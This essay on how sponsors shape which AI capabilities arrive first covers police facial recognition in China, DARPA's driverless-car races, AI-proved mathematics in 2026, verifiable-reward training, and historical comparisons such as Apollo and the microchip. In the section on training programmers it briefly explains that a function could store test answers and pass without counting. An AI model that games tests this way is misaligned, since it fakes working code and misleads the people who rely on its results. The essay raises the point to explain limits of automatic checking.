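The neural network that sorted the products is another weak point, because it identified the intended customer correctly only about 72 percent of the time. If it mistook some police products for commercial ones, part of the growth in police software would be counted as commercial. The estimate barely changed when the economists kept only the products that the network had classified with more confidence, so misclassification probably isn't the main explanation.

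### From protests to shop software

A second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examined why the police bought facial recognition. It used a database of news reports that recorded 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a district rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something normally varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

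A fast-growing city might have more protests and also buy more technology, without one causing the other. To deal with this, the researchers used weather such as thunderstorms, which can affect whether people gather in the street but give the police no obvious direct reason to buy facial recognition. Local weather alone predicted unrest poorly, so they combined it with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. When they counted only the unrest that this combination predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

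Companies whose first police contract followed a period of high unrest released around 10 more products over the next two years, a 48.6 percent increase, with about five of them commercial. Their chance of starting to export also tripled. These figures are much larger than those in the earlier study because they measure the effect of the whole contract, including the money and reputation it brought, not just the additional data.

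This is some of the best evidence that a sponsor can change what AI companies build. Officials who feared protests ended up helping companies sell software to shops, which the officials had no particular reason to want. It supports the view that demand directs invention, and suggests that a sponsor with exclusive data can matter more than one with only money.

But neither study shows that the police changed the order in which AI gained its abilities. By 2014, Facebook's researchers had already used photographs from its users to build a program that matched faces almost as well as people do. Beraja and colleagues describe most of the new Chinese products as "micro-inventions", or improvements on something that already works. They also studied only facial recognition. Bombardini asked whether China had come to specialise in it compared with other kinds of AI, and the answer would be better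 evidence about the order than a count of products. If police contracts drew engineers away from translation or robotics, for example, those abilities might have come later.

The benefit to commercial customers is also modest evidence that AI abilities improve together. Police video helped improve products for shops because the two uses needed nearly the same skill, so the same video might not have helped a computer translate a sentence.

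### Three races for $5.5 million

Driverless cars have had sponsors for much longer than facial recognition has. DARPA's army vehicle project of the 1980s ended in disappointment. In 2004 the agency tried a prize, offering $1 million to the first team whose vehicle completed a desert course without a driver (DARPA, 2004). The military wanted vehicles that could average at least 15 to 20 miles an hour across rough country.

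No vehicle got further than about seven miles. DARPA announced a second race the next day, and 195 teams entered, as DARPA (2014) recalls. This time five vehicles finished. The third race moved from the desert to streets in Victorville, California, where the cars had to merge, park and deal with other traffic. The table draws on DARPA's *Grand Challenge*, MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) and Electronic Design's *Boss Collects $2 Million Paycheck In DARPA Urban Challenge*:

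| Race | Course | Finishers | Best result | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | None of 15 | About 7 miles | $1 million, unclaimed |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 5 of 23 | Stanford, in 6 hours 53 minutes | $2 million |
| November 2007 | 60 miles of streets | 6 of 11 | Carnegie Mellon, in just over 4 hours | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |

Stanford's car, Stanley, averaged about 19 miles an hour, within the range the military wanted. It learned what the road looked like as it drove, whereas the programmers of the 1980s army vehicle had to describe the road in advance. A laser measured the ground just ahead, and Stanley's software treated the smooth part as road and looked for the same colours further away in the camera image. When the light changed, the software updated those colours.

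DARPA paid $5.5 million in prizes, about half the value of its 1984 contract for the army vehicle. The races cost more than that in total, because DARPA also had to organise them and the teams needed cars, equipment and staff. But a sponsor that offers a prize pays no prize money if nobody succeeds, and it doesn't have to choose the best team beforehand.

Google's car project came directly out of the races. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, recalls in *DARPA's Impact on AI* that Google's co-founder Larry Page was watching when Stanley won. Page later persuaded him to start the project that became Waymo, and most of its early staff had competed in DARPA's races. Thrun thinks self-driving cars wouldn't exist without DARPA, which probably gives the agency too much credit. Other sponsors were interested too, since in 1995 German researchers drove a Mercedes from Bavaria to Denmark with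 a computer doing most of the steering. But DARPA did bring the right people together, and it may have advanced the modern industry by several years.

### Billions of dollars and missed dates

Companies then spent far more than DARPA had. General Motors bought the driverless-car company Cruise in 2016 and put more than $10 billion into it, about 1,800 times DARPA's prize money. Ford promised $1 billion to Argo AI, another driverless-car company, in 2017. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in a single funding round in 2024. The attraction was that a working driverless taxi would remove the cost of a driver from every trip.

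The companies and their leaders expected results much sooner than they got them:

- In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years.
- In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021.
- In 2017 General Motors planned to start a large driverless taxi service in 2019.
- In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

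Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, 13 years after the last DARPA race. Most of its rivals gave up. Uber handed its driverless-car unit to another company in 2020, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024.

By September 2026 Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities, including Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, but nearly half of its miles there had no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If a car costs $1 a mile to run and half its miles are empty, each mile with a passenger costs $2. So a car can drive well and still be an expensive way to run a taxi service, though human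 taxi drivers also travel empty between customers.

### Why more money didn't bring the cars sooner

A car can learn to stay in its lane fairly quickly because every minute on the road provides examples. Rare events are much harder to prepare for. If a lorry drops ladders in front of a car once in every million miles of driving, a company with 500 test cars, each covering 100 miles a day, will see this about once every 20 days. Collecting 100 examples would take about five and a half years, and ladders are only one of thousands of odd things that can turn up in the road.

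Simulators help a great deal because engineers can recreate an event and vary it thousands of times, but the engineers have to know about the event first. They also need to predict how other people will react, because the car won't learn much about real drivers from a simulated one who always brakes sensibly.

Showing that the car is safe takes even longer. Americans have roughly one road death for every 100 million miles they drive. If deaths occur at random at a rate r per mile, the chance of driving N miles without one is

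P = e^(−rN)

We can be 95 percent confident that a driverless car is no more dangerous than a human driver if it drives so far without a death that a car as dangerous as a human would have only a 5 percent chance of doing the same. That distance is about 3/r, or 300 million miles, which would take the fleet of 500 cars more than 16 years. A major software change would also weaken the earlier evidence, because the new version might make new mistakes. Companies can get an answer sooner by counting minor crashes, which are more common but are an imperfect guide to deaths.

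Mistakes on the road can also kill people, unlike failed proofs, so a company can't let a car learn by trial and error. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber stopped testing for months. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended Cruise's permits.

More money would probably have saved some time, because it could have paid for more cars, more miles and better simulators. Money also determined which companies kept working on self-driving cars. Alphabet could keep funding Waymo from its advertising profits through years when less patient owners gave up. Still, despite strong demand and many rich sponsors, companies didn't deliver a widespread service by the dates they had promised. This is strong evidence that technical difficulty can delay a capability that customers want badly.

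Driverless cars are also evidence against a strong version of the idea that general models gain all abilities at the same time. A chatbot can explain the rules at a junction without being able to drive through one. Waymo has borrowed methods from language models, but it still needed its own sensors and recordings, and millions of miles on real roads.

### Mathematics in 2026

AI progressed much faster in mathematics. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students (AFP, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*). Huawei mainly sells phones and telecommunications equipment and Xiaohongshu runs a social network, so neither depends on customers who want mathematics.

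AI began solving research problems at about the same time. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that in May an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known question about how many pairs of points can be exactly the same distance apart. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In October it released 706 significant results at once.

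On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. These points determine how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from mathematicians' estimates. It was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for a proof with AI's help, according to Understanding AI.

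Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He chose the general approach, and Claude did more and more of the work until it was well ahead of him. He doesn't yet understand every part of the result, which is about 17 million lines long.

Mathematicians could nevertheless confirm the proof within a day because it is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof has to include the steps that a normal proof leaves for expert readers to fill in, and a program checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones. The mathematicians also checked that Alpöge had proved the original hypothesis and not an easier statement that looked like it. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups declared full confidence in the proof on 21 November.

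### How a model learns from a checker

The same kind of automatic checking can also supply verifiable rewards for training a model. In a simple form, the training works like this:

1. The developer gives the model a problem with a known answer. For example, how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 can you divide evenly by 3 or by 5? There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but six numbers are on both lists, so the answer is 47.
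2. The model writes several attempts, including its reasoning. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. Suppose that two out of eight reach 47, while the other six count the shared numbers twice and answer 53.
3. A program compares each answer with the correct one. It gives the two successful attempts a score of 1 and the others 0.
4. The training software adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.
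5. The developer repeats this with a very large number of other problems.

The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the rest:

adjustment = score − average score

The average in this example is 0.25, so each successful attempt gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The model becomes more likely to remove the numbers it has counted twice, although nobody wrote out the correct reasoning for it. DeepSeek used a version of this method to train R1.

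If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, none differs from the average, so every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. This helps explain why an ability can stay weak for years and then improve quickly, since training can't start until the model occasionally gets something right.

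When a grader checks only the final answer, a model can reach 47 by a lucky mistake and receive the full reward. Lean prevents this by checking the reasoning too. It also works for questions whose answers nobody knows, as long as the questions are stated correctly.

### The same training for programmers

To train a model to program, a developer can keep the same procedure and change the checker. The model might have to write a function that counts the multiples of 3 or 5 up to any number. The checker runs the function and tests whether it returns 47 for 100, 7 for 15 and 0 for 1. Attempts that pass all the tests get the reward.

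A wrong program can pass its tests more easily than a wrong proof can pass Lean. A function could store those three answers and pass without being able to count anything. Developers can add tests and keep some hidden, but they can't test every possible input. In this respect, mathematics is better suited than programming to developing the method, even though programming brings in far more money.

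The two abilities are closely connected in other ways. A model does better at both if it can break a long task into steps, notice an error and try another approach. A proof in Lean is a computer program, so a model that gets better at writing Lean gets better at one kind of programming. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including the work of improving AI.

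### Who paid for the proof

Hardly anyone was offering money for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute has a $1 million prize for one, but its president says the rules predate AI, and the institute hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The prize money would have covered Anthropic's operating costs for about eight minutes at its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026.

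The money came from elsewhere. By then, Anthropic's customers paid for nearly all of its operations, and they probably spent more on programming than on anything else. OpenAI relied more on investors. Both companies could use models and chips they had paid for with other purposes in mind, much as neural network researchers once used chips that video-game players had paid for. Without that money, Alpöge would have had no model to work with.

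Mathematics is therefore evidence against the idea that a capability comes early because customers want it, but not against the idea that it needs money. Even the first point is uncertain, because customers who wanted better programming gave the companies a reason to improve training with verifiable rewards, which may have helped mathematics too. A famous proof is also good publicity. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that Anthropic sold its shares to the public on 19 November, the day before Alpöge's announcement. The proof can't have persuaded the buyers, but earlier results that autumn might have impressed some of them.

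The variety of sponsors is better evidence that difficulty mattered. OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei, Xiaohongshu and DeepSeek had quite different sources of money, and all built models with strong mathematical abilities. They may partly have copied one another, but copying succeeded only because the method worked. Companies had also copied one another's plans for driverless cars, and most achieved little.

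The economists' model of invention can account for this. A good automatic checker raises η, the productivity of each researcher, so the same spending produces more progress. No checker can judge a complete car trip in advance, and even a good simulator leaves out some of what happens on a real road. So money may produce results faster in mathematics than in driving, even if customers would pay a hundred times more for a driverless car.

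It is less clear how far the results in mathematics support the idea that general models gain many abilities together. Models have improved at proofs and programming together, but Understanding AI raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the proof doesn't extend much beyond such subjects, so a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding plan can't be checked against a correct answer, and the couple can try only one. If automatic checking explains most of the recent progress, a sponsor that wants some other ability early might get more for its money by finding a reliable way to test that ability than by paying for a larger model.

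## Comparisons with the atomic bomb, the Moon programme, the microchip and past AI funding cuts

People who try to predict who will pay for the next generation of AI models often reason from past cases. Those who expect a government to take over cite the atomic bomb or the Moon landings, while those who expect the money to run out cite earlier cuts to AI research. The microchip gets less attention, although its early history has more in common with AI's.

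### The bomb and the Moon

The Manhattan Project tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, three and a half years after President Roosevelt first approved the work. NASA's Apollo programme landed people on the Moon in 1969, eight years after Congress agreed to fund it. People usually conclude from these projects that a determined government can develop a very difficult technology quickly if it spends enough.

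The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* tests that lesson against federal energy research, which politicians had often wanted to run in the same way. Costs are in 2008 dollars:

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 | 1974–2008 |
| Total cost | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
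| Peak share of federal spending | 1% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Peak share of national output | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Main customer | Government | Government | Private buyers |

Apollo's cost depends on what one counts. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* estimates it at $309 billion in 2025 dollars, including ground facilities, salaries and other overheads.

The government was the only customer for the atomic bomb, so nobody had to make it cheap. The government also funded the work on terms that few private investors would have accepted. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million, and it eventually cost $2.2 billion at the prices of the time, 15 times as much. Early in 1944 congressional leaders in effect let the War Department spend whatever it wanted, without knowing what the money was for. The army also paid for two kinds of fuel, uranium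 and plutonium, because it wasn't sure that it could produce enough of either.

Both projects also had a goal that anyone could recognise, which makes it easier for a sponsor to know when to stop. Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. NASA later told Congress that the programme had met its objectives and needed no money for 1974.

General AI has no such end point. People can argue for years about whether a system does "most" of the intellectual tasks people can do, and customers start asking for a better model soon after they get a new one. Companies can also sell unfinished versions, whereas an unfinished bomb or Moon rocket would have had no buyers, so the government had to pay until the end. A coding agent that often fails is already worth money to a programmer, so AI companies can use sales of one model to help pay for the next. Those sales also give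 them a reason to improve whatever their current customers use.

Energy research resembles AI more closely in this respect. It had to satisfy private buyers, who wanted energy to be affordable, reliable and clean, aims that sometimes conflicted. The government spent more on energy research than on Apollo, over a much longer period, with results that most people consider less impressive. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress set up to support plants too risky for industry, closed in 1986, partly because oil had become cheap again.

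But energy research never attracted private money on the scale that AI has. The largest cloud companies are on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. That is about 1 percent of American output, assuming output of about $31 trillion, and more than twice the share that either the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. Some of the money will pay for data centres abroad or in later years, but the figure leaves out what these companies spend from their own profits. By comparison, the $33.7 billion that defence leaders wanted for science, technology and autonomous systems is about 0.1 percent of output.

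Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* estimates that repeating the whole lunar effort at the same share of economic output would have cost $702 billion in 2019. Output has grown since, so the equivalent in 2026 is about $1 trillion. Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease computing come close to that on their own, though they are spread over many years.

### Proposals for a government AI project

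In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop general AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted something similar that June in *Situational Awareness*. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028, as the national security agencies became deeply involved.

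Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the military value of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compared a lead of a year or two in superintelligence with the advantage that stealth, guided weapons and better sensors gave the American-led coalition against Iraq in 1991. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thought China could catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms, so the US government would have to protect the laboratories' secrets.

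One reply is that armies also depend on electricity, steel and computers, which governments mostly buy from private industry. A country can let anyone make steel and still keep its submarine designs secret. If general AI is like steel, the military can use a commercial model and protect only its own data and the software it builds around the model.

This reply is weaker if the model needs little else to be dangerous. A thief who copied a model that could plan and carry out a cyberattack by itself would already have most of the weapon. Training such a model also requires huge numbers of advanced chips, which governments can monitor and restrict, much as they try to control uranium enrichment. So a government might take charge of the frontier labs for security reasons without becoming their main funder.

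Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in 2025 that a government race for superintelligence would alarm other countries, which might sabotage the effort. The original Manhattan Project was secret, but a modern version would need data centres and power stations that satellites could easily see.

President Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission in November 2025 compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's aim is narrower than building general AI. It is a Department of Energy programme to train AI on the government's scientific data and speed up research. At the beginning of December 2026 the frontier labs were still private businesses. Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028, so he may still be right about government control.

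If he is, the order in which capabilities arrive could change much more than it has with the Pentagon as one small customer among many. A government that controlled most of the chips could put cyberattacks and weapons research before office work, though it might still start with programming and AI research to speed up the rest.

### The first customers for microchips

A microchip, or integrated circuit, combines many transistors and their connections on one piece of material. In the 1950s the American armed services badly wanted smaller and more reliable electronics, and each paid for its own solution. They got little from this research, according to Slomovic's *Anteing Up* (1988). The navy spent about $5 million on a method of assembling circuits automatically, but by the time it was ready, new ways of making transistors had overtaken it. The army spent $26 million on tiny modules. The air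 force backed "molecular electronics", blocks of material that would do the work of a circuit without containing recognisable parts.

The microchip didn't fit any of these programmes. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first one in 1958 without government money, although he knew the government was interested. The next year Robert Noyce of Fairchild found a practical way to manufacture microchips.

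The government was much more useful as a customer. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided not to use microchips in its new range of computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for Apollo's guidance computer, and the air force soon chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Computer History Museum's *1962* puts NASA's purchases for the guidance computer at 200,000 chips, at $20–30 each, or $4–6 million in all. Slomovic gives the government's share of all American microchip sales in the following years. The last column subtracts its purchases from the total:

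| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Government share | Other purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

The government never cut back its microchip purchases in these years, but its share fell because other customers' purchases grew much faster. That growth surprised even people in the industry. In 1964 Noyce thought military and space uses might still take as much as 55 percent of microchips in 1970, but their share was well below that by 1967.

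Prices fell quickly too. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) put the average microchip price at $20 in 1963 and projected $1 by 1970. In late 1964 manufacturers were quoting about $3 for a simple logic chip to customers who ordered nearly 100,000, and by the time of the article Fairchild was selling one for 99 cents. These weren't identical products, so the prices show that chips were getting cheaper more reliably than they show how fast.

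Early orders helped to lower prices because manufacturers learned by making chips. Suppose a factory's first 100,000 chips cost $20 each to make, and the cost falls by 25 percent every time total output doubles. After d doublings,

cost = $20 × 0.75^d

A company that makes office computers will pay at most $3 for a chip. After six doublings of total production, each chip still costs $3.56 to make, and after seven it costs $2.67. The computer company therefore starts buying only when the factory has made around 10 million chips, and somebody else has to pay for those. The air force could pay for them because a lighter, more reliable guidance computer made the whole missile better.

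The government also paid manufacturers while work was in progress, told them in detail what had failed, and often required a second company to make the same chip, which spread the knowledge. Langlois, in *Computers and Semiconductors*, adds that the government tended to give research contracts to established electronics companies but bought far more from newer, specialised ones. He puts the government's share of the semiconductor market at under 10 percent by the mid-1970s. By then commercial buyers were also deciding what came next. Makers of electronic calculators, not the armed forces, prompted the invention of the microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip, which Intel introduced in 1971.

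The microchip is therefore the closest parallel to using one application to fund general AI. Like AI, it was a general technology that could be sold long before it was finished, and one customer with a pressing need, the government, made it good enough for others. The government spent only $402 million on microchips from 1962 to 1968, less than 2 percent of what Apollo cost.

Slomovic considers the argument that without those purchases the industry would still have appeared a few years later, because telephone exchanges and large computers needed better components. She doesn't think the history can settle this, since new chips suggested new uses while existing uses created demand for new chips. Military demand probably did affect which materials were adopted. The armed forces wanted devices that worked over a wide range of temperatures, which favoured silicon over germanium even though silicon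 was still harder to purify.

### Why the order of customers reversed

AI reached its customers in roughly the opposite order. Developers and consumers were already using OpenAI's models when Anthropic began supporting the military in 2024, so it was too late for the Pentagon to do for general AI what it had done for microchips.

A first purchase cost far more for early microchip buyers than it does for AI users. A microchip buyer needed thousands of expensive parts and had to design a machine around them. An AI company pays most of the cost of training before it has any customers, and can then let someone try the model for almost nothing. This gives it a strong reason to seek millions of users right away, a larger market than any army could offer.

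Reliability also mattered less to AI's first customers than to the microchip's. Nobody can repair a missile's guidance computer in flight, and microchips were attractive because they rarely failed. By 1964 those in the Apollo computer had run for 19 million hours with two failures. Early chatbots were less reliable than the people whose work they did, but a programmer could test the result and a student could ignore it, while an officer choosing targets can't safely do either.

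Investors paid the high early costs of AI before the product was good enough, as the air force had done with microchips. The air force only needed its missile to work, even if nobody else ever bought a chip, but investors needed a very large market. That gave the labs a reason to build abilities that many kinds of customer would use.

The military's experience after it lost its leading position in microchips may be a better guide to its future in AI. By the 1970s, companies had little interest in making small numbers of chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation. In 1979 the Defense Department started its own programme to develop very fast chips. The budget grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion, and some of the best manufacturers stayed out because they feared that security rules would restrict their other sales. The Pentagon can buy general AI abilities cheaply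 because others have paid to develop them, but it may have to pay heavily for abilities that no one else wants.

### Is late 2026 like the earlier cuts?

AI lost sponsors after the ALPAC report on machine translation in 1966, around the time of the Lighthill report in 1973, and when the market for Lisp machines collapsed in the late 1980s. In the autumn of 2026, investors' worries about AI raised the question of whether this would happen again. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reported in late November that major share indices had fallen by 4 to 6 percent in three months. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reported that companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American index, lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week and then recovered part of it.

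A fall in share prices affects a company when it next needs to raise money, as OpenAI found that autumn. It doesn't reduce the money the company already has, because investors are trading shares with each other. ARPA's decisions in the 1970s had a more direct effect, because a laboratory whose contract ended had no money for salaries.

The sponsors are also different:

| | 1966–1974 | Late 1980s | Late 2026 |
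|---|---|---|---|
| Main funders | A few government agencies | DARPA and companies buying expert systems | Customers, technology companies, shareholders and lenders |
| Income from customers | Almost none | Modest, mostly for specialised programs | About $27 billion in one quarter for OpenAI and Anthropic together |
| Borrowing | Negligible | Small by comparison | More than $305 billion of bonds in a year from the largest cloud companies |
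| Main complaint | Results fell short of promises | Programs were brittle and special computers too expensive | Profits may not justify the spending |

The last row probably shows the most important difference. Earlier sponsors withdrew largely because AI didn't do what they had hoped. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis while investors worried about whether AI companies could earn enough. Better technology doesn't remove that worry, because competition can pass most of the benefit to customers, just as XCON's savings went to the company that used it.

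Having many funders is some protection. If a laboratory has one sponsor with a 20 percent chance of leaving in a given year, it has a 20 percent chance of losing everything. If it has four such sponsors who decide independently, the chance of losing all four is

0.2⁴ = 0.0016

or about one in 600. But AI's funders don't decide independently. If all four are watching the same figures for AI revenue, they may all leave in the same bad year, and the chance is closer to the original 20 percent.

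The Bank of England's main concern is that these connections are getting stronger. A data centre can involve several lenders and companies. Typically, a separate company borrows the money to build it, and a large cloud company promises to rent it for many years. The loan doesn't appear among the cloud company's debts, but the rent is due whether or not it finds AI customers. A chipmaker may also guarantee payments by the businesses that buy its chips. A shortfall in AI revenue can hurt the cloud company, the lender and the chipmaker at the same time. The Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies' debts and such commitments exceed $4 trillion. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that some private lenders have become choosier about which data centres they will finance.

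The borrowing is also growing very fast. In September, the Bank of England put all AI-linked debt raised worldwide at about $450 billion, roughly twice the 2025 level, according to Dünya's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı*. In July, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had called the pace of investment historically unprecedented, but it found little sign that other businesses were struggling to borrow as a result.

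Existing income makes a sudden stop in AI funding less likely. TVN24's *Wielki bank obawia się bańki i ostrzega przed "gwałtowną korektą"* reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in December 2025 that the AI companies had positive cash flow, unlike many companies in the internet bubble of the late 1990s. That was true of the large technology companies but not of OpenAI. OpenAI's cash would cover about three years of losses at the late-2026 rate, but the company needs much more revenue or more investors to buy all the computing it has promised to buy.

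So the conditions of late 2026 look less like those before an AI winter than those before an ordinary financial crisis, in which a useful industry has borrowed too much. Such a crisis could still change which capabilities come first. Companies short of money would probably protect programming, which pays now, and cut work that might pay in ten years. ARPA made a similar choice when it stopped funding Shakey but started funding speech recognition. But the chips would still be usable after their owners went bankrupt, and whoever bought them cheaply could train models that the original owners could not afford.

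### Missing failures and changed purposes

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are only two cases, and people remember them because they succeeded. If governments started 20 crash programmes and four worked, people who remembered all four successes but only one of the 16 failures would think such programmes succeed 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is 20 percent. Proposals for AI programmes rarely mention failures such as the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project is a closer match than the atomic bomb, but it is much less inspiring to cite in a recommendation to Congress.

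People also choose comparisons that suit the sponsor they already favour. The Manhattan Project suggests secrecy and military control, while the microchip suggests early government orders followed by private markets. Both resemble AI in some ways, so a speaker can defend either comparison. Choosing selectively is a little harder after checking how many customers each programme had, what counted as success and what use its unfinished versions had.

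Sponsors' own histories also distort the record. In his mid-1960s foreword to Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, General Bernard Schriever, who ran the air force's research and development, attributed the microchip's birth and growth to wise policy at the Defense Department, dynamic management by his own command and a spirited response from industry. The booklet presents the microchip as the first useful product of molecular electronics, the programme that Kilby's invention hadn't fitted into. The air force hadn't planned the invention, though it did deserve credit for giving Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract soon afterwards and for buying so many chips.

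Even an honest account can make a programme look more purposeful than it was if its purpose changed along the way. The Whirlwind computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is famous as the ancestor of the American air-defence system. The navy began paying for it in 1944 as part of a flight simulator, which was supposed to take two years and cost $875,000. Its designer, Jay Forrester, decided to build a general-purpose computer instead, and by 1947 he expected the computer alone to cost almost $3 million. According to the National Research Council, the navy's research office planned to cut the project's budget from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951. The project then found a new sponsor, which wanted the computer for air defence.
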